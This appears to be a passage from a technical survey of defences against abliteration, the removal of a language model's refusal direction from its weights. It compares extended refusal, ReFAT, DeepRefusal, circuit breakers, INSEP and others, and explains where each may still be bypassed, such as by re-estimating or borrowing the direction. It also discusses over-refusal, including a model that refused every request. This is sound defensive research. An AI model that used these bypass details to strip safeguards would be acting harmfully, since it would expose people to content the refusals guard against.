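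The length and structure of training responses can also change how a model represents refusal. For example, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that training on reasoning chains spread the strength of the refusal direction across layers. The best-known attempt to use such an effect as a defence is extended refusal. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues designed it to resist abliteration and described it in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025).

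An extended refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, then explicitly declines the request and ends with a short ethical reason. When asked how to forge email addresses for phishing, a model trained on these refusals describes email spoofing, then refuses, then explains that such attacks are illegal and lead to identity theft and financial loss. Abu Shairah and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write extended refusals to 4,289 harmful requests. They added 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers to preserve the models' general abilities, and fine-tuned three chat models on the combined 10,000 examples.

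They then abliterated both the original models and the fine-tuned ones. For each model they estimated new candidate directions and chose the one that reduced refusals most while leaving more than 70% of responses coherent. Another language model judged the responses to 550 harmful questions. In the table, each arrow goes from the value before abliteration to the value after it. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

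| Model | Refusal rate (%) | Coherent responses (%) | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 100.0 → 20.7 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 47.5 → 46.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, extended refusal | 100.0 → 92.7 | 100.0 → 89.1 | 46.4 → 41.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, original | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 65.6 → 64.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, extended refusal | 100.0 → 90.9 | 100.0 → 98.7 | 65.0 → 64.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, original | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 60.9 → 59.6 |
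| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, extended refusal | 100.0 → 96.7 | 100.0 → 96.2 | 59.6 → 54.4 |

After the attack, all three defended models still refused more than 90% of the questions, while the refusal rate of one undefended model fell to 13.63%. The attack also damaged the defended models' general abilities more. Two of them lost about five points on MMLU, and the smaller Qwen model's perplexity, a measure of error in predicting ordinary text, rose from 26.7 to 49.5. The defence itself lowered MMLU scores by about one point before any attack.

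The refusal rates may be somewhat too high. Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, gave the same attacked models rates of 90.4% for Llama 2, 94.6% for the larger Qwen model and 89.3% for the smaller one. Both judges sorted responses into safe and unsafe, so they could have counted nonsense, or a harmless overview with no refusal after it, as a refusal. About 11% of the attacked Llama model's responses were incoherent. If the judge counted all of these as refusals, the share of coherent refusals would be nearer 82%, still far above the undefended model's 21%.

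A more important gap is the lack of a control group. Only the defended models received extra refusal training, on 4,289 harmful requests. Without copies of the original models trained on the same requests with short, ordinary refusals, we can't separate the effect of the format from that of the extra training.

Abu Shairah and colleagues did not measure over-refusal either, but Kim and Kim provide some indirect reassurance. Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of harmless questions that sound dangerous when the refusal statement came at the beginning of the response, and 58% when it was moved to the middle, where extended refusal also puts it.

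### Dispersed signal or misplaced measurement

Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that their training spread the refusal signal over many dimensions. But the attack might also have failed because it measured the signal in the wrong place.

Attackers usually estimate the refusal direction at the end of the prompt, when an ordinary chat model is about to write either "I'm sorry" or the start of an answer. A model trained on extended refusals first describes the topic, much as it might when answering a harmless question, and can refuse several sentences later. The difference in means at the end of the prompt may then mostly reflect that the topic is dangerous. Refusal could still depend on a single direction that only becomes important after the description ends.

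To support their interpretation, Abu Shairah and colleagues measured the distance between the average final activations for harmful and harmless requests. In the smaller Qwen model, abliteration reduced this distance by 38% in the original version and by 13% in the defended version. The reduction was also smaller in the defended versions of the other two models. The researchers think this is why the defended models could still recognise harmful requests.

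The distances do not predict refusal well. In Llama 2 after abliteration, the distance was 83 in the original model and 61 in the defended one, yet the original refused 21% of the harmful questions and the defended model refused 93%. Distance between averages is also an odd measure of dispersal, because the difference that remains after the attack lies along a single direction, which an attacker could estimate and remove too.

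The loss of general ability is better evidence. The candidate directions that reduced refusals more also tended to lower MMLU scores and raise perplexity, which suggests that refusal had become entangled with the model's other abilities. This would hinder an attacker even if refusal still lay along one direction. But after the attack, the larger Qwen model still refused 91% of the questions, lost only half a point on MMLU and remained almost fully coherent. The attack seems to have removed little from that model that mattered for refusal or general ability, as one would expect if it had missed the relevant direction.

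Measuring activations later in the response, or removing several directions at once, could help to settle whether extended refusal disperses the signal. Refusals that survived both attacks would be much stronger evidence that it does. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, describe extended refusal as spreading refusal over token positions, but note that its evaluation relied on the usual estimate of the refusal direction. By their count, the evaluation tested one ablation attack, compared no competing defences and did not repeat runs with different random seeds. Their own benchmark of seven defences does not include extended refusal.

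The variation in first tokens may also have contributed. An extended refusal opens with its topic, so its first token changes from one request to the next, which should raise the stable rank of the training targets. Abu Shairah and colleagues did not measure stable rank, so we can't tell from their results how much this mattered.

### Safety built in during pretraining

A developer can also intervene before refusal training, by changing the text from which the model first learns language. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested whether this makes refusal harder to remove. They used versions of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, whose training data combined up to four measures:

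- filtering out unsafe text
- rewriting unsafe passages as educational or cautionary ones
- tagging text as harmful or safe
- including dialogues in which a model refuses

They compared six such versions, including one trained on unfiltered data, with four ordinary chat models. Adding an ablated copy of each brought the total to 20 systems. Each system received 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, and GPT-5 judged whether it refused each one.

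The version that combined all four measures lost the fewest refusals to ablation. Adding either tags or refusal dialogues to the filtered and rewritten data also helped. The version with only filtering and rewriting refused the most harmful requests before ablation but lost many of those refusals afterwards, so a high refusal rate in normal use did not predict how well refusal would survive. Refusals of harmless requests stayed rare throughout.

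Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that safety training should spread its signals across the model, and that training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach. Their comparison of six versions does not test the second claim directly, because none of them had refusal dialogues as its only safety measure. The evidence for that claim comes from ordinary chat models such as the standard SmolLM2, which differ from the test versions in other ways. With only 50 harmful requests, a measured refusal rate near 50% also has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

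A more basic problem is Agnihotri and colleagues' choice of direction. By their description, they subtracted each group's own average from its activations, pooled the results and took the direction of greatest variation, rather than the difference in means. But subtracting the averages removes the difference that the usual attack uses. Suppose harmful requests lie at (4,0) and (4,2), and harmless ones at (0,0) and (0,2). After the subtraction, both groups lie at (0,−1) and (0,1), so all the variation is in the second coordinate. Ablation then deletes that coordinate and leaves the groups at (4,0) and (0,0), as far apart as before.

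Refusals fell sharply in several of the models, so the chosen direction must have mattered there. Where refusals survived, the attack may have removed something unrelated to refusal. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3, an ordinary chat model without special protection, lost no refusals. But when Brugere and colleagues ran five other attacks on the undefended Qwen 3 of the same size, it scored only 0.34 out of 1 on their combined measure of safety and usefulness, the second-lowest result among their eight undefended models. Its apparent resistance to ablation therefore probably came from how Agnihotri and colleagues estimated the direction, and the same could be true of the SmolLM2 versions that held up best.

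## Training the model to refuse while its refusal signal is being removed

Training on varied or extended refusals changes what the model imitates, but the developer can't directly control whether its refusal signal spreads out internally. A more direct approach is to attack the model during training. The developer removes the refusal signal from the activations, trains the model to refuse anyway, and repeats this with new requests, hoping the model will learn to base refusal on something else as well.

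Most methods of this kind minimise a loss with two parts:

−log p(refusal | harmful request, damaged activations) − log p(helpful answer | harmless request)

At each step, training damages the model's activations, computes the loss and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The first part of the loss is small only if the model refuses despite the damage, and the second part discourages it from refusing everything. The methods differ mainly in how the damage is chosen.

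This is a form of adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks against it. An alternative, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), attacks the model through the text of requests. It keeps a pool of harmful requests and automatically searches for wordings that defeat the current model. Yu and colleagues calculate that this takes 2,566 times as many runs of the model as ordinary refusal training. Successful prompt attacks tend to push activations against the refusal direction, so removing that direction can imitate them with less compute.

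### Removing a direction that changes during training

Yu and colleagues call their method refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT). It uses 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, 5,000 harmless conversations, and 150 harmless requests that sound dangerous. Every four training steps, ReFAT runs the current model on a small sample of harmful and harmless requests and recomputes the difference in means at each layer, because the activations change along with the weights.

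ReFAT removes these directions from the activations of harmful requests half of the time. For a harmful request x and its refusal y, the loss is therefore

−½ log p(y | x, directions removed) − ½ log p(y | x)

Harmless requests keep their activations intact and contribute the usual loss on a helpful answer. After training, the model runs normally, with nothing removed.

Because training leaves harmless requests intact, the model might learn the shortcut of refusing whenever the component along the refusal direction is missing. In Llama 3, harmless requests have a component along this direction, so a value of exactly zero would show that it had been removed. But the attack Yu and colleagues used for testing sets the component to its average on harmless requests, which removes this sign, and ReFAT still worked. The table shows the attack success rates.

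| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

The models in the middle column trained on the same refusals without any removal, a control that the study of extended refusal lacked. The difference between the last two columns therefore comes from the removal. ReFAT needed about 50% more forward passes than ordinary refusal training and had little effect on over-refusal. Compliance with harmless requests that sound dangerous went from 97.2% to 97.6% in Llama 3 and from 92.4% to 88.4% in Mistral, where ordinary refusal training caused the same drop.

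Removing the refusal direction still affected how the defended Llama 3 began its answers. The model often opened in a friendly, compliant tone and then declined or explained why the request was harmful, so the attack apparently hadn't changed its decision. Some prompt attacks still worked, especially those that led the model to answer in another language or in slang. Yu and colleagues suggest estimating the direction from more varied requests.

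They also argue that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst change an attacker could make to the activations. To test this, they compared the direction with 99 random vectors of the same length, ranking each by how much it reduced the probability of a refusal relative to a compliant answer. Refusal directions from the last few layers ranked near the top. But this is a weak test, because random vectors are unlikely to be close to the worst direction. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, with any given direction, so a vector with a similarity of only 0.1 to the worst direction would probably rank above all 99. The test shows that removing the refusal direction does far more damage than removing a typical random vector, but a deliberate search might find a much more damaging change.

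### Choosing which direction to remove, and where

DeepRefusal, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, removes one fixed direction at random places. Before training, it estimates many candidate directions and keeps the one that best controls refusal when added or removed. During training, it changes the activation h at each layer and token to

h′ = h − QM(h·r̂)r̂

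Q is drawn once per layer and M once per token at that layer. Each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and removal happens only where both are 1. With p = 0.5, this is a quarter of all positions on average.

DeepRefusal also trains the model to recover after it has begun to comply. For some harmful requests, it supplies the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer and trains the model to refuse from there. The full loss is

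−0.2 log p(refusal | harmful request, start of a harmful answer) − 0.8 log p(correct response | request)

The model is trained to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones helpfully. Random removal of the refusal direction applies to both kinds of request, so the model also learns to answer harmless requests without that direction, which ReFAT does not train it to do. The training data contains 2,000 harmful requests, 4,000 harmless ones and 500 examples meant to limit over-refusal.

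Xie and colleagues then estimated a new direction on each defended model and removed it. The attack succeeded on 0.2% of harmful requests in Llama 3 8B, compared with 83.5% after ordinary refusal training on the same data. In Gemma 7B, the rates were 0.0% and 77.5%. The defended Llama 2 7B was much more vulnerable than the other two defended models, with a rate of 36.9%, compared with 73.3% after ordinary refusal training.

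How often training removes the direction matters a great deal. These are the results for Llama 3:

| Probability p | Share of positions where removal happens | Attack success after removal | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Removing the direction at only a few positions during training gave almost no protection. Later layers can write it again, and attention can copy it from tokens where it is still intact, so the model can keep using it. Training with p = 1 prevents this, but the model then refused half of the test's harmless requests, which were chosen to sound dangerous. The recommended setting, p = 0.5, scored 3.3% here and 0.2% in the main results, so the results also vary somewhat between runs or evaluations.

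Xie and colleagues also tried two variants closer to ReFAT. Giving each layer its own direction left the attack success rate at 77.4%, and re-estimating the directions during training left it at 75.8%. ReFAT does both, yet it reduced the rate to 10.4% on the same model.

The difference may lie in the attacks. Yu and colleagues removed each layer's own direction at that layer, while Xie and colleagues removed a single direction at every layer. Each defence therefore did well against the kind of removal it had trained with. The tests also differed in strength, as the undefended Llama 3 answered 53% of harmful requests in one and 92.5% in the other. Xie and colleagues offer another explanation, that the directions they re-estimated during training were unstable and often failed to control refusal. However, DeepRefusal does not depend on one exact estimate, since attacks that constructed the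 direction in three other ways succeeded on at most 1.3% of requests. Testing defences against the same set of attacks, as Brugere and colleagues later did, makes such comparisons easier to interpret.

### Training against the most damaging layer

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, abliterated Llama 3.1 8B with and without SEAM and TAR, two defences designed to stop harmful fine-tuning. On one set of harmful requests, abliteration succeeded 85% of the time on the original model, 73% with SEAM and 26% with TAR. However, TAR also lowered the model's MMLU score from 68% to 47%.

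These rates are for a persistent attacker. Kuo and colleagues edited one layer at a time at several strengths, producing up to 96 altered models, and counted an attack on a request as successful if any of them gave a harmful answer. But the ten edits that did best on separate test requests achieved, on average, 85% of the full search's success.

Their own defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), runs a version of this attack inside the training loop. It takes harmful requests with both a harmful answer and a refusal, estimates a direction at every layer, and abliterates each layer in turn. It then selects the layer whose abliteration makes the harmful answers most likely. To save time, it repeats this search only every ten steps. If ℓ is the abliterated model's loss on the harmful answers, ART minimises

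−log ℓ − 2 log p(refusal | harmful request)

where the second term uses the intact model. Minimising −log ℓ increases ℓ, which makes harmful answers less likely after abliteration. The logarithm keeps this from getting out of hand, because its gradient is that of −ℓ divided by ℓ. The same change in ℓ therefore counts half as much when ℓ is 2 as when it is 1. ART computes the gradient of the first term using the abliterated weights but applies the update to the original weights, an approximation that avoids differentiating through the abliteration.

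ReFAT and DeepRefusal train the model to refuse even when its refusal signal has been removed. ART only makes such a model less likely to write the harmful answers, so the model could satisfy the objective by writing something else, even nonsense. The table gives attack success rates for Google's one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 before and after adding ART. Prefilling means starting the model's answer with a compliant phrase.

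| Starting model | Abliteration | Abliteration and prefilling |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% → 49% | 96% → 67% |
| SEAM | 80% → 64% | 76% → 68% |
| TAR | 76% → 55% | 66% → 56% |

ART helped in every case, but abliteration was more successful against ART combined with SEAM or TAR than against ART alone. With ART, refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 11% in the original model and from 3% to 9% with SEAM, but fell from 13.5% to 5% with TAR.

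On Llama 3.1 8B, ART reduced the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65%. It did not reduce the success rate of harmful fine-tuning, which was 76.6% of requests before and 76.8% after. With ART and TAR combined, the success rates were 67% for abliteration and 43% for fine-tuning. Both the training and the test abliterated only one layer at a time, so these figures don't show how ART would perform against the more common edit that removes a direction from every layer.

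### Searching for the most damaging change

Removing the refusal direction assumes that the developer knows which signal an attacker will target. Latent adversarial training does without this assumption by searching for a harmful change to the activations of each example. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the objective as

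min over weights of [ max over δ of loss(h + δ, y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, y is the correct output, and δ is the change, with length at most ε. The search starts with a small δ and repeatedly moves it in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Whenever δ grows longer than ε, the method shortens it to ε. Training then updates the weights to reduce the loss with δ in place.

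The original method looks for any change to the activations that spoils the correct output. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a targeted version, which looks for the change that makes a particular harmful answer most likely. The training data pairs each harmful request with a refusal and a harmful answer, and includes a separate set of ordinary conversations to preserve general ability. The search changes activations at four layers, with a separate limit on the size of the change at each layer, and only at the tokens of the request. With these changes in place, training makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely.

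This training worked well against prompt attacks. Prefilling succeeded on 49% of harmful requests to the original Llama 3 8B, 14% after ordinary refusal training, and 7% after Sheshadri and colleagues added adversarial changes to both the activations and the input vectors during training. Their method took about nine times as much computation as ordinary refusal training, while R2D2 took more than 6,500 times as much on Llama 2.

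Latent adversarial training gave little protection against removal of the refusal direction. Yu and colleagues tested the Llama 3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained this way and released, and found an attack success rate of 45.0%, compared with 53.3% for the original model. Xie and colleagues also tested the method on Llama 3 and measured 91.0%, compared with 92.5% without it. Casper and colleagues state that they changed activations during training to prepare the model for unfamiliar inputs, not to stop attackers who can change activations.

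The limit on the length of δ could explain the gap. Suppose a model refuses whenever the first coordinate of its activation is greater than 2, and harmful requests lie at (4,1). If δ can have a length of up to 3, it can move them to (1,1), and the model answers. Training can fix this by moving harmful requests to (8,1), because the same δ then moves them only to (5,1), and the model still refuses. Removal, however, sets the first coordinate to 0 regardless of its size, which leaves (0,1). A model can therefore learn to withstand limited changes by strengthening the same signal, without learning a second one. A stronger signal doesn't help against removal, so ReFAT and DeepRefusal favour learning a different signal more strongly.

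### Latent adversarial training makes refusal more concentrated

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, expected latent adversarial training to spread refusal out. They compared three versions of Llama 2 7B: the original chat model, one given the untargeted latent training, and one given embedding-space training, which applies similar changes to the vectors that represent the input tokens. For each version, they paired 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones and subtracted the harmless request's activations from the harmful one's in each pair. They used singular value decomposition to find the perpendicular directions, or components, that account for most of these differences.

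| Version | First component | Second component | First two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% | 54.2% |
| Embedding-space training | 43.8% | 4.8% | 48.6% |
| Latent adversarial training | 54% | 20% | 74% |

The differences became more concentrated after latent training, mostly because the second component grew. If the percentages are shares of the total squared length, the stable rank is 1 divided by the first share. That gives about 2.0 for the original model, 2.3 after embedding-space training and 1.9 after latent training, so by this measure latent training made little difference. The components may also include differences in topic between the harmful and harmless requests, as in Labunets's stable-rank measurements.

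Abbas and colleagues then removed a single direction from each version and measured how many of 520 harmful requests it still refused. They estimated these directions from the version being tested and from other versions.

| Version under attack | Own direction | Direction from the original | Direction from the latent-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding-space training | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
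| Latent adversarial training | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

With its own direction removed, the latent-trained model refused 3.5 percentage points less often than the original. The standard error of this difference is about 2.4 points if we treat the two results as independent, so the difference could be due to chance. The experiment shows no benefit from latent training here, but it doesn't firmly establish that the training reduced refusals.

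The clearest finding is in the last column. Embedding-space training seemed to give the best protection, with the model still refusing 38.1% of requests when the attacker removed its own refusal direction. But refusals fell to 13.7% when the attacker used the direction from the latent-trained version, and even the original model's direction lowered them more than the defended model's own. Refusal in the defended model therefore still depended heavily on a single direction, and much of the apparent protection must have come from a poor estimate of that direction.

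The borrowed direction also worked better against the original model than that model's own direction. Latent training seems to have produced a cleaner version of a signal that all three models share. An attacker with the weights could therefore train a copy of the model in the same way to get a better direction. But Abbas and colleagues studied only one model and one kind of removal, so this may not hold for other models or for the targeted version of the training.

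### What moves during R2D2 training

Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, followed a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model through R2D2 training. The loss in their version is

L = L_clean + 0.5 L_away + 0.5 L_toward

L_clean is the ordinary loss on helpful conversations. L_away penalises each token of a harmful answer by −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that token, and excludes tokens that are already very unlikely. L_toward is the usual loss on a refusal. Lan and colleagues compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning on helpful conversations, starting both from the same base model.

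The table shows how the R2D2 model changed. "Fixed attacks" are prompts written once and reused at every step, while "new attacks" come from a fresh search against the model at each step. The over-refusal figures are for harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Training step | Success of fixed attacks | Success of new attacks | Over-refusal | Fully helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
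| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% | 15% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% | 25% |

At step 50 the model was safe only because it refused everything. As it became more useful, it became vulnerable again, much more so than the fixed attacks showed.

At each stage, Lan and colleagues looked for the direction that best controlled refusal, considering only directions whose removal hardly changed the model's output on safe requests. In the R2D2 model, the best direction was in a late layer up to step 100 and in the first layer by step 250. Attacks began to succeed again over the same period. In a model given ordinary fine-tuning, the best direction had moved to an early layer by step 50, and that model was much easier to attack throughout. The move therefore isn't specific to adversarial training, and it doesn't seem to protect the model.

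The best direction under a particular selection rule moved, but the whole refusal signal did not necessarily move with it. Some directions in late layers still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but the rule excluded them because removing them disturbed safe requests too much. The early direction was also a poor substitute for the late one, scoring about 0.20 for producing activations typical of refusal, compared with about 0.97.

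Removing the direction in the first layer had the opposite of the usual effect. At step 500, it lowered the success rate of the fixed attacks from 25% to 0.3% and raised over-refusal from 22.8% to 36.4%. Removing three directions from that layer stopped all the attacks, but over-refusal reached 96.8% and only 3.3% of answers to ordinary requests were still fully helpful. The first-layer direction may therefore carry information the model needs to recognise a request as safe, or to read the attack text at all.

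Lan and colleagues also found no sign that refusal had spread over more directions. Effective rank, which resembles stable rank but gives more weight to weaker directions, stayed between 1.23 and 1.27 under both kinds of training. But they calculated it from average differences between harmful and harmless requests at various layers and token positions, and averaging hides variation between requests. If three kinds of harmful request had refusal signals along three perpendicular axes, as in the earlier example, and did so identically at every layer, each average would be a multiple of (1,1,1) and the effective rank would be 1. The result is evidence against large changes in the average direction between layers, but it can't rule out different directions for different requests.

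### Why a backup signal may not be enough

Training against removal can clearly make refusal harder to remove, but the evidence that it does so by spreading refusal across more directions is weak. Latent adversarial training made the signal more concentrated, and R2D2 barely changed the rank of the average directions. ReFAT and DeepRefusal performed much better against removal, but neither Yu and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues measured how many directions encoded refusal after training.

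A model could learn a second refusal signal and still be easy to attack. Suppose its activations have two coordinates and it refuses when either is greater than 1, with harmful requests at (4,0) and harmless ones at (0,0). If the first coordinate is removed during training, the model learns to raise the second as well, and harmful requests move to (4,4). Removing the old direction then leaves (0,4), and the model still refuses. But an attacker who estimates the direction again gets (4,4), which contains both signals. Removing that direction leaves (0,0), so the model no longer refuses.

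The backup would be more useful if some harmful requests raised only the first coordinate and others only the second. As in the earlier examples, removing the difference in means would then leave part of each signal, which could be enough for a refusal. A second signal that appears only in later layers could also survive, because an attacker who measures an earlier layer would miss it. DeepRefusal held up against directions estimated on the defended model, so unless those estimates missed the relevant direction, it must have done more than add the simplest kind of backup.

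Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, try to create several signals deliberately. They repeat the training loop in rounds. Each round searches for a direction that controls refusal in the current model, using the optimisation method of Wollschläger and colleagues, and adds it to the directions from earlier rounds. Training then removes all of them at once:

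h′ = h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length one that span all the directions found so far. In the example, the first round would remove (1,0) and the second would add (1,1)/√2 to the directions being removed. These two directions span the whole plane, so the model would need a third coordinate to keep refusing.

The training data consists of 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 4,700 harmless requests with answers, all written by the original model. Coalson and Hong found that responses from other models, which differ in tone and structure, made it harder for new refusal signals to develop. On harmful requests, the loss rewards the model for refusing while its refusal directions are removed. On harmless requests, no directions are removed, and the loss penalises any difference between the trained model's predictions and the original's.

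Their requirement for a new direction is weak, because the direction only needs more than 0.00001 of its length outside the span of the earlier ones. Two almost identical directions could qualify. However, they report that the trained models have several directions that control refusal independently, and that prompt attacks can't suppress all of them. Six prompt attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, and the models complied with 88.5% of harmless requests.

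An attacker with the weights, unlike one limited to prompts, can estimate a new direction on the finished model. If three rounds of training move every harmful request to (4,4,4) and leave harmless ones at the origin, the difference in means is (4,4,4), and removing that one direction erases all three signals. More rounds would not solve this, because every new signal would become part of the same difference in means. To resist the attack, the signals would have to vary between requests or appear in different layers, but a loss that only rewards refusal after a direction is removed does not require either.

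## Changing where harmful and harmless requests lie in activation space

The training methods described so far control what a model does once its refusal signal is gone, but they don't constrain where its activations lie. A developer can also train the activations themselves, and researchers have tried this in two opposite ways. Circuit breakers and the methods that grew out of them move the activations for harmful text away from their old positions. INSEP moves the activations for harmful and harmless requests closer together, so that little difference remains between their means.

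### Pushing harmful activations out of place

Circuit breakers act on the activations a model passes through while it writes a harmful answer, not on its refusal signal. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reasoned that an attacker can get past a refusal in many ways, but that the model still needs those activations to write the answer. Their technique, representation rerouting, keeps a frozen copy of the original model and feeds the same text to the copy and to the model in training. If h is the copy's activation and h′ the trained model's, the loss is a weighted sum of two terms:

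max(0, cos(h, h′)) on harmful text

‖h − h′‖ on ordinary text

The first term reaches zero once the new activation is perpendicular to the old one, in any direction. The second term keeps ordinary activations where they were. Training begins with all the weight on the first term and gradually shifts weight to the second until the two are equal.

Llama 3 refuses most harmful requests, so it rarely produces the activations that need rerouting. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the request from some examples, leaving only the harmful answer. They also added refusals to the ordinary text so that the model would keep refusing. As a result, the refusal direction probably stays where an attacker expects to find it, but removing it should help the attacker less.

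Suppose the original model needs a large first coordinate to write a harmful answer, and represents harmful text at (3,0,0) and ordinary text at (0,0,3). Rerouting moves the harmful text to (0,3,0). The difference in means is now (0,3,−3), and an attacker who removes that direction moves both groups to (0,1.5,1.5). This erases the difference between the groups, but the first coordinate is still 0, so the model can't write the harmful answer.

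In Llama 3 8B, an attack that shifts activations along refusal-related directions succeeded on 91.2% of harmful requests before rerouting and 8.7% after. The success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. The refusal rate in a sample of ordinary user conversations rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. A rerouted model may also respond to a harmful request with broken text instead of a refusal, which prevents harm but gives the user no explanation.

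Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, replaced the angle with a distance. Their method, RepBend, minimises

½‖v_safe‖ − α‖v_unsafe‖ − β·S + γ·KL

Each v is the trained model's activation minus the original model's, so the first two terms keep activations for safe text close to their original values and push those for unsafe text away from theirs. S is the average cosine similarity among the trained model's activations for unsafe requests. Raising S makes these activations point in more similar directions, which is meant to make refusals consistent. KL measures how much the trained model's predictions on safe text differ from the original's.

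Yousefpour and colleagues also tested abliteration on Llama 3 8B. The attack succeeded on 80% of one set of harmful requests in the original model, 34% with circuit breakers and 6% with RepBend. Yet RepBend had increased the distance between harmful and harmless activations, especially in the later layers. As in the three-coordinate example, a model can apparently resist abliteration even when the two groups are easy to tell apart. The result may not hold for other models, since Brugere and colleagues later found that rerouting gave almost no protection against ablation in Qwen 2.5 7B.

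RepBend's second term has no lower limit. Moving unsafe activations ten times further away always reduces the loss, so the developer has to stop training at the right moment. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, avoid this with a triplet loss, which compares two distances. For harmful text it is

max(0, dist(h′, c) − dist(h′, h) + m)

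where c is the average of the new harmful activations and m is a margin. The loss is zero once an activation is closer to c than to its old position by at least m. With a margin of 5, distances of 6 and 8 give a loss of 3, while distances of 2 and 10 give zero and the push stops. A matching loss on harmless text keeps each activation closer to its old position than to c. Triplet training therefore separates the two groups explicitly, which neither of the earlier losses does.

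Simko and colleagues also trained a variant in which a small extra network searches for harmful activations that the defence has missed. The table compares how well the methods defend Llama 3 8B against an attack that adjusts the model's input vectors directly.

| Version | Attack success rate | Score on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.2% | 75.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 29.3% | 75.4% |
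| RepBend | 39.0% | 49.1% |
| Triplet | 12.2% | 74.3% |
| Triplet with adversarial search | 4.9% | 74.9% |

The measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. A second judge, which tends to decide from the opening words even if nonsense follows, put the last success rate at 75.6%. RepBend's loss of mathematical ability also contrasts with the average drop of only about one point that Yousefpour and colleagues measured over eight ability tests. The main tests of triplet training attacked the prompt or the input vectors, so they don't show how it would fare against someone who edits the weights.

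### Making the two groups overlap

Brugere and colleagues designed INSEP specifically to defend against abliteration. It trains the model until harmful and harmless requests overlap along the direction the attacker would estimate, rather than moving harmful activations somewhere new. It is not a defence against harmful fine-tuning, which doesn't use that direction.

At each training step, INSEP calculates the difference in means from the current activations at the last token of each request. It then finds every request's position along that direction, p = h·r̂, and measures separability as

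d = (mean p of harmful − mean p of harmless)² / (variance of harmful + variance of harmless)

If the harmful requests average 6 and the harmless ones 0, and both variances are 1, then d = 36/2 = 18 and the groups hardly overlap. If the means are only 1 apart and both variances are 2, then d = 1/4 = 0.25 and the groups mostly overlap. Shrinking all the activations by the same factor doesn't lower d. Halving every position in the first example gives a gap of 3 and variances of 0.25, so d is still 9/0.5 = 18.

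A model can reduce d by bringing the means together or by spreading each group out, and INSEP does both. In one layer of Llama 3.2 1B, 150 training steps reduced the gap between the means from 2.13 to 0.09 and increased the standard deviation within each group from 0.39 to 1.33. Training for up to six times as long barely changed the overlap along this direction.

The method measures d at every layer and averages the w largest values. If the values at four layers are 18, 8, 2 and 0, the result is 18 for w = 1, 13 for w = 2 and 7 for w = 4. Averaging over all the layers makes the direction harder to find overall, but can leave it easy to find at one layer. Brugere and colleagues use w = 1 by default, so each step works on the layer where the groups are furthest apart.

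This rule provides no stopping point for training, because some layer always has the highest value. An alternative version compares each layer's d with the values obtained after shuffling the harmful and harmless labels, and stops training when no layer's d stands out from the shuffled values. This version did about as well as the standard one on Qwen 2.5 7B but worse on Mistral 7B.

INSEP measures the activations entering each layer, so it leaves the output of the last layer unconstrained. The model usually still needs a linear difference there to choose between refusing and answering.

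### Finding the requests that still stand apart

Two groups can overlap overall while some of their members remain easy to separate. Suppose three harmful requests have positions 2, 6 and 7, and three harmless ones have positions 0, 1 and 5. The means are 5 and 2, both variances are about 4.67, and d is about 0.96. But for the harmful pair at 6 and 7 and the harmless pair at 0 and 1, d is 36/0.5 = 72. An attacker who happened to collect requests like these four would find a direction that separates harmful from harmless very clearly.

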